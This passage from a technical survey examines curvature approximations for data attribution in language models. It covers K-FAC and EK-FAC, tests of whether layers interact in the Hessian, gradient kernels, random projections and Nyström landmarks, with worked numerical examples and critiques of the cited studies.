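Here $A$ holds the second moments of the activations and $B$ those of the backpropagated gradients, with labels drawn from the model. The approximation is exact if activations and backpropagated gradients are independent. (It is enough that products of two activations are uncorrelated with products of two gradients.)

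Martens and Grosse doubted that this would ever hold under realistic assumptions. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that it holds for deep linear networks. With squared error, the backpropagated gradient in such a network is a fixed matrix times the output error, and if the labels come from the model, that error does not depend on the input. Cases like this are useful for checking code. The tutorial by Dangel and colleagues relates each variant of K-FAC to an exact curvature matrix so that programmers can test one against the other.

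A language model applies the same weight matrix at every token, so the gradient for one prediction is a sum of outer products over positions. Merullo and colleagues collected the two factors for a 7-billion-parameter model by averaging over about 20 million tokens as if each were a separate example. This leaves out the terms that link different positions in the same text.

### One layer in numbers

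If $p$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $q$ is an eigenvector of $B$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, then

$$(A\otimes B)(p\otimes q)=Ap\otimes Bq=\lambda\mu\,(p\otimes q).$$

Each eigenvector of the large block therefore comes from a pair of smaller eigenvectors, $p$ and $q$, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Reshaped to match the weight matrix, the eigenvector is $qp^\top$.

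The example below uses a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters. Sizes assume four bytes per number.

| Object | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | 45 million | 0.18 GB |
| Exact Fisher block | $2.0\times10^{15}$ | 8,100 TB |
| Factor $A$ | 17 million | 0.07 GB |
| Factor $B$ | 121 million | 0.48 GB |

The two factors take up 0.55 GB, about 15 million times less than the block. Their 15,104 eigenvectors generate all 45 million eigenvectors of the approximation. For a model with 32 layers and three such matrices per layer, the factors need 53 GB, less than two Lanczos vectors need.

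Multiplying a gradient $V$, in the shape of the weight matrix, by the damped inverse takes three steps, where $P$ and $Q$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$:

1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenbasis: $\tilde V=Q^\top VP$.
2. Divide each entry $\tilde V_{ki}$ by $\mu_k\lambda_i$ plus the damping.
3. Rotate back by computing $Q\tilde VP^\top$.

For this layer the rotations take about $2.7\times10^{12}$ operations, a fraction of a second on a modern GPU.

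### Correcting the eigenvalues

When activations and gradients are not independent, the products $\lambda\mu$ are the wrong eigenvalues. EK-FAC, from George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one. It rotates the gradient of every example into the eigenbasis and averages the squares:

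$$s_{ki}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_k^\top\delta\,h^\top p_i)^2\big].$$

This takes another pass over the data and one more number per weight, 0.18 GB for the layer above.

Two small cases show what the correction can do. In each, a layer with two inputs and one output processes two examples equally often. The last three columns list eigenvalues.

| Inputs, with backpropagated gradients | Exact block | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
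|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) with 1; (0, 1) with 3 | 2 and 4.5 | 10 and 2.5 | 2 and 4.5 |
| (2, 1) with 3; (2, −1) with 1 | 23.5 and 1.5 | 20 and 5 | 20 and 5 |

In the upper case, the eigenvectors are the two axes, and K-FAC gets them right. But it multiplies an average input by an average gradient, even though the large input came with the small gradient, so it ranks the two directions in the wrong order. EK-FAC fixes this error completely. In the lower case, the true eigenvectors are tilted. EK-FAC's correction changes nothing here because it can rescale the directions but not rotate them, so the smaller eigenvalue stays more than three times too large.

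George and colleagues prove that no other eigenvalues, paired with EK-FAC's eigenvectors, give a smaller sum of squared errors over the entries of the block, but they warn that this does not guarantee a better inverse. In practice, the eigenvalue correction often helps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports better influence estimates with the correction than without it, though EK-FAC did worse on convolutional image networks than on plain ones. Convolutional networks reuse their weights across positions in an image, much as language models reuse theirs across tokens.

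### Why it became the default

Data attribution multiplies the inverse curvature by many different gradients. An iterative solver starts again for each gradient and may need hundreds of curvature products. K-FAC and EK-FAC do the heaviest computation once and reuse the result. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) identifies the heaviest step as the eigendecompositions, which take compute proportional to the cube of the layer's width, and notes that the method is most efficient when many queries share them. Both approximations also have no negative eigenvalues, so a little damping makes them safe to invert.

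Keeping only the leading eigenvectors is a poor substitute. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the Arnoldi method, a relative of Lanczos, on a language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. The method gave poor estimates and used about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each pair of examples.

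*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Anthropic, 2023) established EK-FAC for language models. It was the first study to use EK-FAC for influence functions, and it covered models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The method is still standard three years later. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

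### Testing whether layers interact

Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal assumption on the Hessian, with each transformer layer as a block. They drew a random probe $v$ and computed $Hv$ as a difference of gradients. For each block, they then set the rest of the probe to zero, multiplied by $H$ again, and compared the two results within the block. If layers did not interact, the two results would have a relative error of zero and a cosine similarity of one.

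| Model | Blocks | Relative error | Cosine | Squared error plus squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 28 | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 0.311 ± 0.120 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3B, fine-tuned | 24 | 1.214 ± 0.150 | 0.004 ± 0.127 | 1.51 |

They conclude that the assumption can "fail catastrophically". The last column is this report's own calculation, and it supports only half of that conclusion.

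Let $e$ be the relative error, $c$ the cosine, and $\rho$ the length of the masked product divided by that of the full one. For any two vectors,

$$e^2+c^2=1+(\rho-c)^2.$$

The sum is never below one, and it equals one when the masked product is perpendicular to the difference between the two. With an exact Hessian, that difference is the contribution of the probe's entries in the other layers. Those entries are independent of the ones inside the block and average to zero, so in millions of dimensions the two parts should be almost perpendicular. The sum should therefore be close to one. (The column adds the squared spreads, because the average of a square is the squared average plus the squared spread. The means alone give 0.98 and 1.47.)

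The Qwen figures pass, but this doesn't rule out errors that affect both products alike, such as parameter shifts too small to register. If the products are accurate, about 89% of the squared length of $Hv$ within a typical layer comes from the other layers.

The coder figures fail this check. An excess of 0.51 means that the masked product was about 0.7 times as long as the full one but, on average, perpendicular to it. In an exact calculation the masked product is part of the full one, so the two could be perpendicular only if the other layers' contributions cancelled it. That could happen by chance in one block if a few eigenvectors dominated, but it is unlikely in most of the 24, because flipping the probe's signs inside a block turns cancellation into reinforcement.

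Noise is a better explanation, because if each product contained its own noise, the masked product could be long without resembling the full one. Dividing the paper's absolute errors by its relative errors suggests that the coder's products were more than 20 times shorter than Qwen's, so the same amount of noise would cause a much larger relative error. The noise could come from dropout, since Granziol and Juarev kept the coder model in training mode, but they don't give a dropout rate. They also mention mixed-precision arithmetic, and rounding may be the more likely cause. Rescaling the masked probe to length one would also inflate the error, but it would have done the same for Qwen.

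The masked products should add up to the full product if the blocks cover all the parameters, so the existing vectors may be enough to check the coder result. Until someone does, that result is not evidence about curvature. It also doesn't support the paper's statement that fine-tuning may worsen the coupling, because the paper gives no figures for the same model before fine-tuning.

### How much of the coupling concerns K-FAC

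The Qwen result is about the Hessian, while K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two matrices differ by a term that contains the model's own second derivatives and acts largely between layers. In the two-parameter model from the first section, all the coupling between $a$ and $b$ came from this term. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, point out that in any network built from piecewise-linear functions, the term can be nonzero only between layers. Repeating the masked test with Gauss-Newton products would show how much coupling remains without this term.

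Individual entries give a milder picture. *CommuteProp* (2026) measured entries of the Hessian of Qwen2.5-1.5B, divided into parts for training on separate machines. Entries linking different parts were about 7% as large as those within a part at the median, and 5% at the 99th percentile. But there can be many more of them. With 28 equal blocks, cross-block entries of 6% the typical size would give a relative error of 0.30. An error of 0.94 needs entries about half as large in the root-mean-square sense. Since rare large entries dominate such an average, the two results may be compatible: the largest cross-block entry was 52% of the largest within-block one. (The paper prints 0.39 for this ratio, which does not match its own entries.)

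Theory gives some reason to expect weak coupling in language models. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Hessian approaches a block-diagonal form as the number of output classes grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialization. Hong and colleagues found that coupling between layers grew strongly with depth.

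Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, looked for coupling between layers in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They approximated the gradient covariance across several layers by a sum of Kronecker products. Coupling was strongest between the feed-forward layers and the value projections, which produce the content that attention passes between tokens. The approximation is rough. On a network small enough for an exact comparison, it captured 42% of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries with 16 terms and 18% with one. The paper's timings on whole language models used a single term.

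Their behavioural test is also weaker than it looks, because it measures damage in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They rounded the weights of two layer types to four bits and found that rounding both together did more damage than the sum of rounding each alone. Perplexity can show this excess even when the two layer types don't interact in the loss. If a model has a perplexity of 10 and rounding each type independently adds 0.5 to the loss, rounding one type raises perplexity by 6.5 and rounding both raises it by 17.2, which is 4.2 more than the sum of the separate increases.

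### Blocks with different spectra

Even if layers did not interact, their curvature could differ. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used stochastic Lanczos quadrature to estimate the spectra of separate parameter blocks, such as the query or value weights of one layer, and measured how far apart those spectra were. At initialization, the average distance was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT and 83 for GPT-2. For a pretrained GPT-2, it was 19. These are Jensen-Shannon distances, which cannot normally exceed one, so the values must have been rescaled. The spectra of the full Hessians looked similar for the convolutional networks and the transformers, so a whole-model spectrum can hide differences between blocks.

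Damping that barely affects one layer's block can be far larger than every eigenvalue of another's, which is a reason to set damping separately for each layer. The 2023 influence study did so, using a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue.

The Hessian also has structure within each layer. According to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), the Hessian of most transformer weight matrices is close to block-diagonal with one block per row, while query and key matrices have one block per attention head. K-FAC can represent rows separately by making $B$ diagonal, but every row then has the same curvature matrix $A$, up to a scale factor.

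### Which error matters for which use

Dropping the links between layers leaves the trace unchanged, since they lie off the diagonal. EK-FAC also preserves the trace of each block, apart from sampling error and the links between tokens. K-FAC does not preserve it, and gave 12.5 instead of 6.5 in the upper case of the small example. No block has an eigenvalue larger than the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix, so an exact block-diagonal calculation can underestimate sharpness but cannot overestimate it.

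In training, coupling between layers seems to matter little. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), Abreu, Kakade and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters using Gauss-Newton steps. They reached a target loss in 54 steps with the full matrix and in 78 when they treated each layer separately. The layerwise run used half the batch size, so ignoring coupling may explain only part of the difference, although that run also needed shorter steps to stay stable. SOAP, an optimizer that rescales gradients in a Kronecker eigenbasis much as EK-FAC does, took 292 steps. This suggests that approximations within layers slow training more than separating the layers does, though SOAP also differs from a Gauss-Newton step in other ways.

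Data attribution is more sensitive to coupling. Hong and colleagues compared the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, its exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC on the same small networks, which classified images of handwritten digits. They measured how well each matrix's inverse undid the true Hessian, and how well the resulting influence scores predicted the effect of retraining on random halves of the data. For networks of depth 8, each cell of the table gives one step's share of the total curvature error added between the Hessian and K-FAC, then its share of the total loss in attribution accuracy.

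| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of both the error and the attribution loss. Its tables support this for the error in most settings, but the eigenvalues' share of the attribution loss ranged from only 18% to 46% across all the settings tested. Ignoring links between layers caused a small part of the error but almost half of the attribution loss after long training. By then the methods differed less, so the total attribution loss was smaller. The networks also had only ten output classes, so by the theory of Dong and colleagues, their coupling may have been stronger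 than a language model's.

The eigenvalue correction has made almost no difference on language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of a GPT-2-type model for sentences with a particular grammatical feature. The K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97, and the feature appeared in 55.9% of K-FAC's top ten results and 56.1% of EK-FAC's. Damping masks errors in the small eigenvalues, which may explain the contrast with Hong and colleagues, who used none. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length after applying the curvature, which removes errors in overall size. But both methods use the same eigenvectors and ignore the same links between layers, so they could agree closely and still be far from the exact Gauss-Newton result.

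## Gradient covariance and tangent kernels

K-FAC makes the curvature matrix manageable by assuming it has a simple structure. Another approach is to use few examples. A gradient covariance built from a thousand texts has at most a thousand nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the model has, and a matrix with only a thousand rows has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

### Two matrices with the same eigenvalues

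The gradients of $N$ examples form the rows of an $N\times D$ matrix $\Gamma$, where $D$ is the number of parameters. The gradient covariance is the $D\times D$ matrix $E=\frac1N\Gamma^\top\Gamma$. The Gram matrix $M=\frac1N\Gamma\Gamma^\top$ is $N\times N$, and its entries are the inner products between pairs of gradients, divided by $N$.

Suppose $a$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides of $Ma=\lambda a$ by $\Gamma^\top$ gives

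$$\tfrac1N\Gamma^\top\Gamma\,(\Gamma^\top a)=\lambda\,(\Gamma^\top a).$$

So $\Gamma^\top a=\sum_na_ng_n$ is an eigenvector of $E$ with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in reverse, starting from $E$ and multiplying by $\Gamma$, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector over examples gives the weights that combine the gradients into an eigenvector over parameters.

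The Gauss-Newton matrix also has a corresponding kernel. Write the loss curvature of each example as $\nabla_f^2\ell_n=S_nS_n^\top$, and let $S$ be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $S_n$. Then $G=\frac1N(S^\top J)^\top(S^\top J)$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the weighted tangent kernel $\frac1NS^\top KS$. For softmax cross-entropy, the column of $S_n$ for token $c$ is $\sqrt{p_c}\,(e_c-p)$, so the weighting reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. For squared error, no weighting is needed. The tangent kernel of the two-parameter model in the first section had eigenvalues $8$ and $2$. Dividing these by the number of examples, $2$, gives $4$ and $1$, the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

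### Three examples

Take a model with four parameters and three examples whose gradients are $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$. All three examples use the first parameter, and each also has one of its own. The two matrices are

$$M=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad E=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ has eigenvalues $\frac43$, $\frac13$ and $\frac13$, and $E$ has the same three eigenvalues and a zero. The leading eigenvector of $M$ is $(1,1,1)$. Adding the gradients with these weights gives $(3,1,1,1)$, the leading eigenvector of $E$, which points mostly along the shared parameter. The weights $(1,-1,0)$ give $(0,1,-1,0)$, which separates the first two examples.

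The leading eigenvector here is the direction of the mean gradient. Subtracting the mean from each gradient would remove the eigenvalue $\frac43$ and leave the other two unchanged. The meaning of a study's largest eigenvalue can therefore depend on whether the study subtracted the mean, especially early in training, when the mean gradient is large.

When there are too many examples to store the Gram matrix, a program can still multiply by $E$ without storing the gradient of each example. Forward-mode differentiation gives the slope $g_n^\top v$ of each example's loss along $v$. A backward pass through the sum of the losses, each weighted by its slope, then gives $\sum_n(g_n^\top v)\,g_n$, and dividing by $N$ gives $Ev$.

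### Shortening the gradients

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a thousand gradients take up 28 terabytes, although their Gram matrix needs only 4 megabytes. Random projection closes most of this gap by replacing each gradient $g$ with a sketch $Pg$ of length $k$, where $P$ is a random matrix. The guarantee behind it is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, give it in this form: for $n$ vectors and a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

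$$k>\frac{8\ln n}{\epsilon^2},$$

then some linear map to $k$ dimensions satisfies, for every pair $u,v$,

$$(1-\epsilon)\|u-v\|^2\le\|Pu-Pv\|^2\le(1+\epsilon)\|u-v\|^2.$$

With high probability, a suitably scaled matrix of random signs or normally distributed numbers approximately preserves the distances between all pairs of $n$ gradients. Each row gives a noisy estimate of each squared distance, and averaging over $k$ rows makes the probability of a large error fall exponentially with $k$. Because the number of pairs grows as $n^2$, $k$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$ and does not depend on the number of parameters.

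For a thousand gradients and a tolerance of 10%, the formula gives $k=5{,}527$, so each sketch is 22 kilobytes instead of 28 gigabytes. For a million gradients, it gives $k=11{,}053$. Tightening the tolerance to 1% multiplies $k$ by a hundred.

We can see where the error comes from by sketching with a single row of signs. In the three-example case, the first two gradients have an inner product of $1$. If the signs are $s_1,\dots,s_4$, the sketches of these gradients are $s_1+s_2$ and $s_1+s_3$. Their product is $4$ when the first three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and $0$ otherwise. The product has the correct average of $1$, but its variance is $3$, so we need to average over 300 rows to reduce the typical error to $0.1$.

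The error in an inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients, not on how similar they are. At $k=5{,}527$, the estimated cosine between two perpendicular gradients is typically off by about $0.013$. A true cosine of $0.01$ therefore could not be reliably distinguished from zero, even though the lemma's distance guarantee holds.

### Projections fast enough for a language model

Multiplying by a dense $P$ takes about $2kD$ operations. With $k=5{,}527$, projecting the gradient for a 1,000-token text would take nearly twice as many operations as computing that gradient.

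One alternative is the subsampled randomized Hadamard transform. It flips the sign of each entry at random, mixes all the entries with a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, and keeps a random subset of the results. The mixing takes about $D\log_2D$ operations, or 33 per parameter at 7 billion parameters, compared with about 11,000 for the dense matrix. Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, derive the exact variance of its inner products:

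$$\frac{D-k}{(D-1)\,k}\Big(\|u\|^2\|v\|^2+(u^\top v)^2-2\sum_iu_i^2v_i^2\Big).$$

It was within 4% of the measured variance in their tests, while the usual Johnson-Lindenstrauss rate overestimated it by up to 2.5 times.

Sparse projections save work by giving each column of $P$ only a few nonzero entries. *GraSS* (2025) first discards most of the gradient's entries and then applies a sparse projection to the rest, so the work of projecting depends on the number of entries kept rather than the full length $D$. Discarding entries at random is safe only if the gradient's magnitude is spread across many entries. If one entry dominates, a random 1% sample will usually miss it.

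Software for language models often projects each layer's gradient from both sides. The gradient is a sum of outer products $\delta_th_t^\top$ over tokens, so the software can shorten $\delta_t$ and $h_t$ separately without forming the full gradient. According to *GraSS*, this can reduce the complexity of projecting from order $kD$ to order $\sqrt{kD}$. *LoRIF* (2026) counts the product of the two shortened lengths as the effective dimension. If both lengths are 64, the previous section's layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs gets a sketch of 4,096 numbers, compared with 45 million in the full gradient.

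That count makes the method look more accurate than it is. For a gradient from a single token, the squared length of the sketch is the product of two estimates, each based on only 64 random directions. With normally distributed projections, the typical error of this product is 25%, compared with 2.2% for a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. Summing over many tokens and layers averages out some of this error, but the lemma's formula for $k$ does not apply to the product of two estimates.

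All gradients that will be compared must be projected with the same $P$, because sketches from two independent projections have an inner product of zero on average, even when the gradients are identical. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for data attribution, therefore generates each layer's projection from a fixed seed that is the same across machines and training steps. Comparing gradients tolerates more sketching error than inverting a matrix built from the sketches, because inversion magnifies errors in the small eigenvalues.

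### What too few examples do to a spectrum

A small sample limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues and also distorts their sizes. Suppose every eigenvalue of the true covariance is exactly one. With $D$ parameters, $N$ examples and a ratio $c=D/N$, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread between about

$$(1-\sqrt c)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(1+\sqrt c)^2.$$

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which holds for large matrices with independent entries. *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* (Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50,000 samples, where the estimated eigenvalues range from $0.74$ to $1.30$ with 1,000 variables. With 32,000, they range from $0.04$ to $3.24$, a factor of 81, though the true eigenvalues have not changed.

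For 7 billion parameters and 1,000 examples, the law gives 1,000 eigenvalues of about 7 million each, and the rest are zero. Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, so their leading eigenvalues are less distorted. Random matrix theory shows that, for a wider class of covariance matrices, the mean eigenvalue of the sample covariance is correct on average, but the variance among its eigenvalues exceeds the true variance by $c$ times the square of the mean. The trace can therefore be estimated reliably from a small sample, but a long-tailed spectrum may be partly an effect of sampling.

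Short sketches cause the same distortion. For example, a thousand perpendicular gradients of length one have an inner-product matrix whose eigenvalues all equal one. After a Gaussian random projection to $5{,}527$ dimensions, the eigenvalues range from about $0.33$ to $2.03$. The largest is then about six times the smallest, even though the projection preserves every distance between gradients to within 10%.

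The gradient covariance also depends on what counts as one example. *Spectral Lens* (2026) takes one gradient per validation sequence and analyses each weight matrix separately, since the spectrum varies between matrices. Averaging over a sequence of 1,000 tokens divides the variance of independent fluctuations in the token gradients by 1,000. A covariance measured per sequence can therefore be far smaller than one measured per token, and the two are not directly comparable.

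### Approximating the kernel from a subset

The Nyström method computes the kernel only between all $n$ examples and a chosen subset of $m$, often called landmarks. It fills in the rest with

$$K\approx K_{nm}\,K_{mm}^{+}\,K_{mn},$$

where $K_{nm}$ holds the kernel between all the examples and the landmarks, and $K_{mm}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the kernel among the landmarks. As Mahowald and colleagues point out, this amounts to projecting every gradient onto the space spanned by the landmarks' gradients. Whatever lies outside that space is lost, so the approximation can never overestimate an eigenvalue.

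In the three-example case, before dividing by $N$, every diagonal entry of the kernel is $2$ and every other entry is $1$. With the first example as the only landmark, the approximation is $\frac12(2,1,1)^\top(2,1,1)$. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $3$, while the kernel's largest is $4$, and it misses half of the kernel's trace. Adding a second landmark reduces the missing share to 22%.

Pivoted Cholesky, a greedy method, always adds the example that the current landmarks explain worst, and the exact missing trace is available at each step. But Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a small missing trace does not ensure that the landmarks cover every class in the data. On a census data set with two classes, one common selection method needed between 2 and 21 top-ranked landmarks to include both classes, while the missing trace barely changed. An approximation that looks accurate overall can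 therefore leave out a rare kind of example, which may be the kind a safety researcher is looking for.

The data also don't determine how many landmarks to use. In the same experiments, the missing trace on handwritten digits fell as $m^{-0.69}$, so halving it takes 2.7 times as many landmarks, whatever the starting number. Mukherjee and colleagues choose the number using the effective dimension, which is the sum of $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ over all eigenvalues. As described in the section on Lanczos, this roughly counts the eigenvalues above a chosen level $\mu$. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimated it to within 0.72%. At $\mu=10$, the suggested number of landmarks for the digits was 496, but $\mu$ still has to be chosen.

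### Extrapolating from small kernels

Nyström approximation captures large eigenvalues better than small ones, but some quantities, such as the log-determinant, depend on both. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of all the eigenvalues, and it appears in Bayesian measures of model complexity. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, computed it exactly for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images with ten classes. The kernel had 500,000 rows, and the calculation took 8.8 days.

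Lanczos quadrature with 100 steps and 104 probes took 1.8 days and was off by 55%. By the resolution rule in the section on Lanczos, 100 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $10^{-4}$ of the largest, but the smallest were less than $10^{-12}$ of the largest, and adding probes cannot fix that. Fitting a curve to the log-determinants of small submatrices, covering at most 5,000 images, took 1.5 hours and was off by 0.02%.

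Even an exact method needs high-precision arithmetic, because forming $K=JJ^\top$ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of $J$. If $J$ has rows $(1,10^{-4})$ and $(1,0)$, the top left entry of $K$ is $1+10^{-8}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to $1$, and the smaller eigenvalue of $K$ becomes zero.

The curve fit gives only one number. *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* extrapolates the whole spectral density. Random matrix theory provides a rule for how the spectrum changes when one keeps only a random submatrix, and the method runs this rule in reverse to predict the spectrum of a larger matrix. From 2,048 rows of a ResNet-50 kernel, it predicted the spectrum at 50,000 rows in 26 seconds, while a direct calculation took almost 19 hours. The two densities differed by 2.9% in total variation, and the mean eigenvalue was off by 2.4%. However, the researchers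 had first removed the near-zero eigenvalues from the full kernel, which is impossible when the full kernel is unavailable.

The paper also claimed that picking rows at random makes the rule valid for almost any matrix. The same group corrected this mistake in *Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) and traced it to a misreading of an earlier theorem. The rule requires a random rotation of the matrix, and a random choice of rows is not enough in general. The measured errors for the ResNet-50 kernel are still valid, but they don't guarantee that the method will work on another kernel.

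Their newer method is designed for covariance matrices, which the old rule gets wrong. It keeps the number of samples fixed and increases the number of variables. The companion matrix, which has a row for each sample, is a sum with one term per variable, so adding similar variables adds similar terms. When independent random terms are summed, their R-transforms, which are functions computed from their spectra, also add. Multiplying the number of variables by $\tau$ therefore multiplies the companion's R-transform by $\tau$, and converting back gives the new spectrum.

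On a matrix of inner products between images, extrapolating from 1,000 rows gave an error in the distribution of log-eigenvalues of 0.58% at 2,000 rows, 1.42% at 4,000 and 3.70% at 8,000. The error more than doubled each time the number of rows doubled, so the method cannot yet be used to extrapolate from thousands of rows to billions. The prediction at 8,000 rows took 8 seconds instead of 580. The method also did well on the Hessian of a logistic regression with 32,000 variables, but it does not apply to Hessians with negative eigenvalues in general. The paper gives no test for deciding which of the two methods suits a given matrix.

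### Kernels at larger scale

Mahowald and colleagues reduced both dimensions of the kernel for ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced the training images with 500 synthetic ones optimized to stand in for them, projected the gradients, and combined the results into a still smaller set. A kernel model built from five combined gradients classified 76% of test images correctly and agreed with the original network on 78%. For each class, between 31 and 41 eigenvalues made up 95% of the trace.

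The researchers conclude that kernels are now practical for thousands to tens of thousands of examples. The accuracy figures support this for predicting classes, which depends mainly on the leading eigenvectors, but they provide little information about the small eigenvalues. The low rank is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured it on synthetic images made to summarize the data compactly.

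Mukherjee and colleagues tried to guarantee a result rather than only measure it. Their method explains a network's internal representation of an input by ranking landmarks, each scored by its kernel value with the input times a weight $\omega$ from a fitted model. They apply Hutchinson's trace estimator to the network's outputs, using random combinations of them to avoid computing a gradient for each one, and then sketch the gradients.

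The certificate covers the set of top-ranked landmarks. If the kernel estimate for a landmark has variance $V$, and $\eta$ is the probability of error allowed for that landmark, its score gets a margin of $\omega\sqrt{V/\eta}$ on either side. The method certifies the set only if the lowest score in it, minus its margin, exceeds every other score plus its margin. The exact kernel would then give the same set, except with the chosen total probability of error. The certificate applies to one input and one fitted model, and does not establish whether the landmarks caused the network's behaviour.

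Such a certificate is hard to obtain. With 12 landmarks and a total error probability of 5%, each margin is 15.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 landmarks it is 141. In a worked example on a network with 1,864 parameters, the required gap was 76 times the actual gap between the fifth and sixth scores. Refitting the weights alone produced a required gap 28 times the actual one, so a better kernel estimate would not have been enough. The larger experiments used small networks on census records and handwritten digits. Deleting the ten top-ranked landmarks reduced the model's confidence more than any of 20 random deletions in only two of six settings.

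### Kernel eigenvectors as features

An eigenvector of the tangent kernel has an entry for each example, so we can check what the examples with large entries have in common. Lin tested whether the leading eigenvectors match features that a network is known to use. The idea relies on a linear approximation of the trained network, which may not be accurate for networks like these.

The clearest test used the clock-style addition from the first section, in which a network with one hidden layer learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29 using sine and cosine waves that are known exactly. Lin compared the kernel's eigenvectors with the values of each wave on every example. The spectrum had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. The eigenvectors in the first group matched waves in $a$ and in $b$, and those in the second matched waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$.

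The second group appeared just when the network began to answer unseen sums correctly, long after it had memorized the training examples. The first group was there before training. Lin traces it to how the inputs encode the numbers, which makes two examples similar only if they share a number. An eigenvector can therefore match a feature that the network has not learned yet, so a comparison with the untrained network is essential.

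For a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task, Lin summed the squared cosines between eigenvectors and the waves that each run relied on. In a repeat run with perfect test accuracy, the scores for the best-matching waves ranged across layers from 68% to 98% of the maximum. In another run, with 67% accuracy, these scores ranged from 43% to 68%. Random vectors scored far lower in both runs.

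An early version of the paper also covered a toy model that stores more features than it has neurons. The final version, presented in Lin's abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, replaces it with the language model Gemma-3-270M. Lin used 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories, chosen so that the next word and the model's prediction had the same part of speech. The model's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so the full kernel would have 268 million rows. Lin instead computed a related matrix with 655,360 rows, one for each pairing of a passage with one of the 640 numbers in the model's internal state. Lin then used the Lanczos algorithm to find 25 leading eigenvectors per layer.

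The score was the probability that an eigenvector ranks a random passage with a given grammatical feature above a random one without it. Lin chose the best eigenvector using half the passages and scored it on the other half. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

| Feature of the next word | Kernel | PCA |
|---|---|---|
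| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel had a small but consistent advantage. It did better on 13 of 14 features, by 0.034 on average over all 14, and in 49 of 55 comparisons when three repeats with other passages are included.

But it may not come from the gradients. In Lin's formulas for the one-layer transformer, the kernel for the final weight matrix of the feed-forward layer combines a fixed matrix over outputs with the inner products of that layer's hidden activations. Its eigenvectors over examples are therefore the same as those from uncentred PCA on the hidden activations. In a deeper model such as Gemma, the gradients add a factor that varies between examples, but the hidden activations are still part of the kernel. The PCA baseline used activations from the residual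 stream instead. Running PCA on the hidden activations would show how much the gradients contribute.

Lin also notes that the evidence is correlational. Nobody has yet changed a model along one of these eigenvectors and checked whether its grammar changes as predicted.

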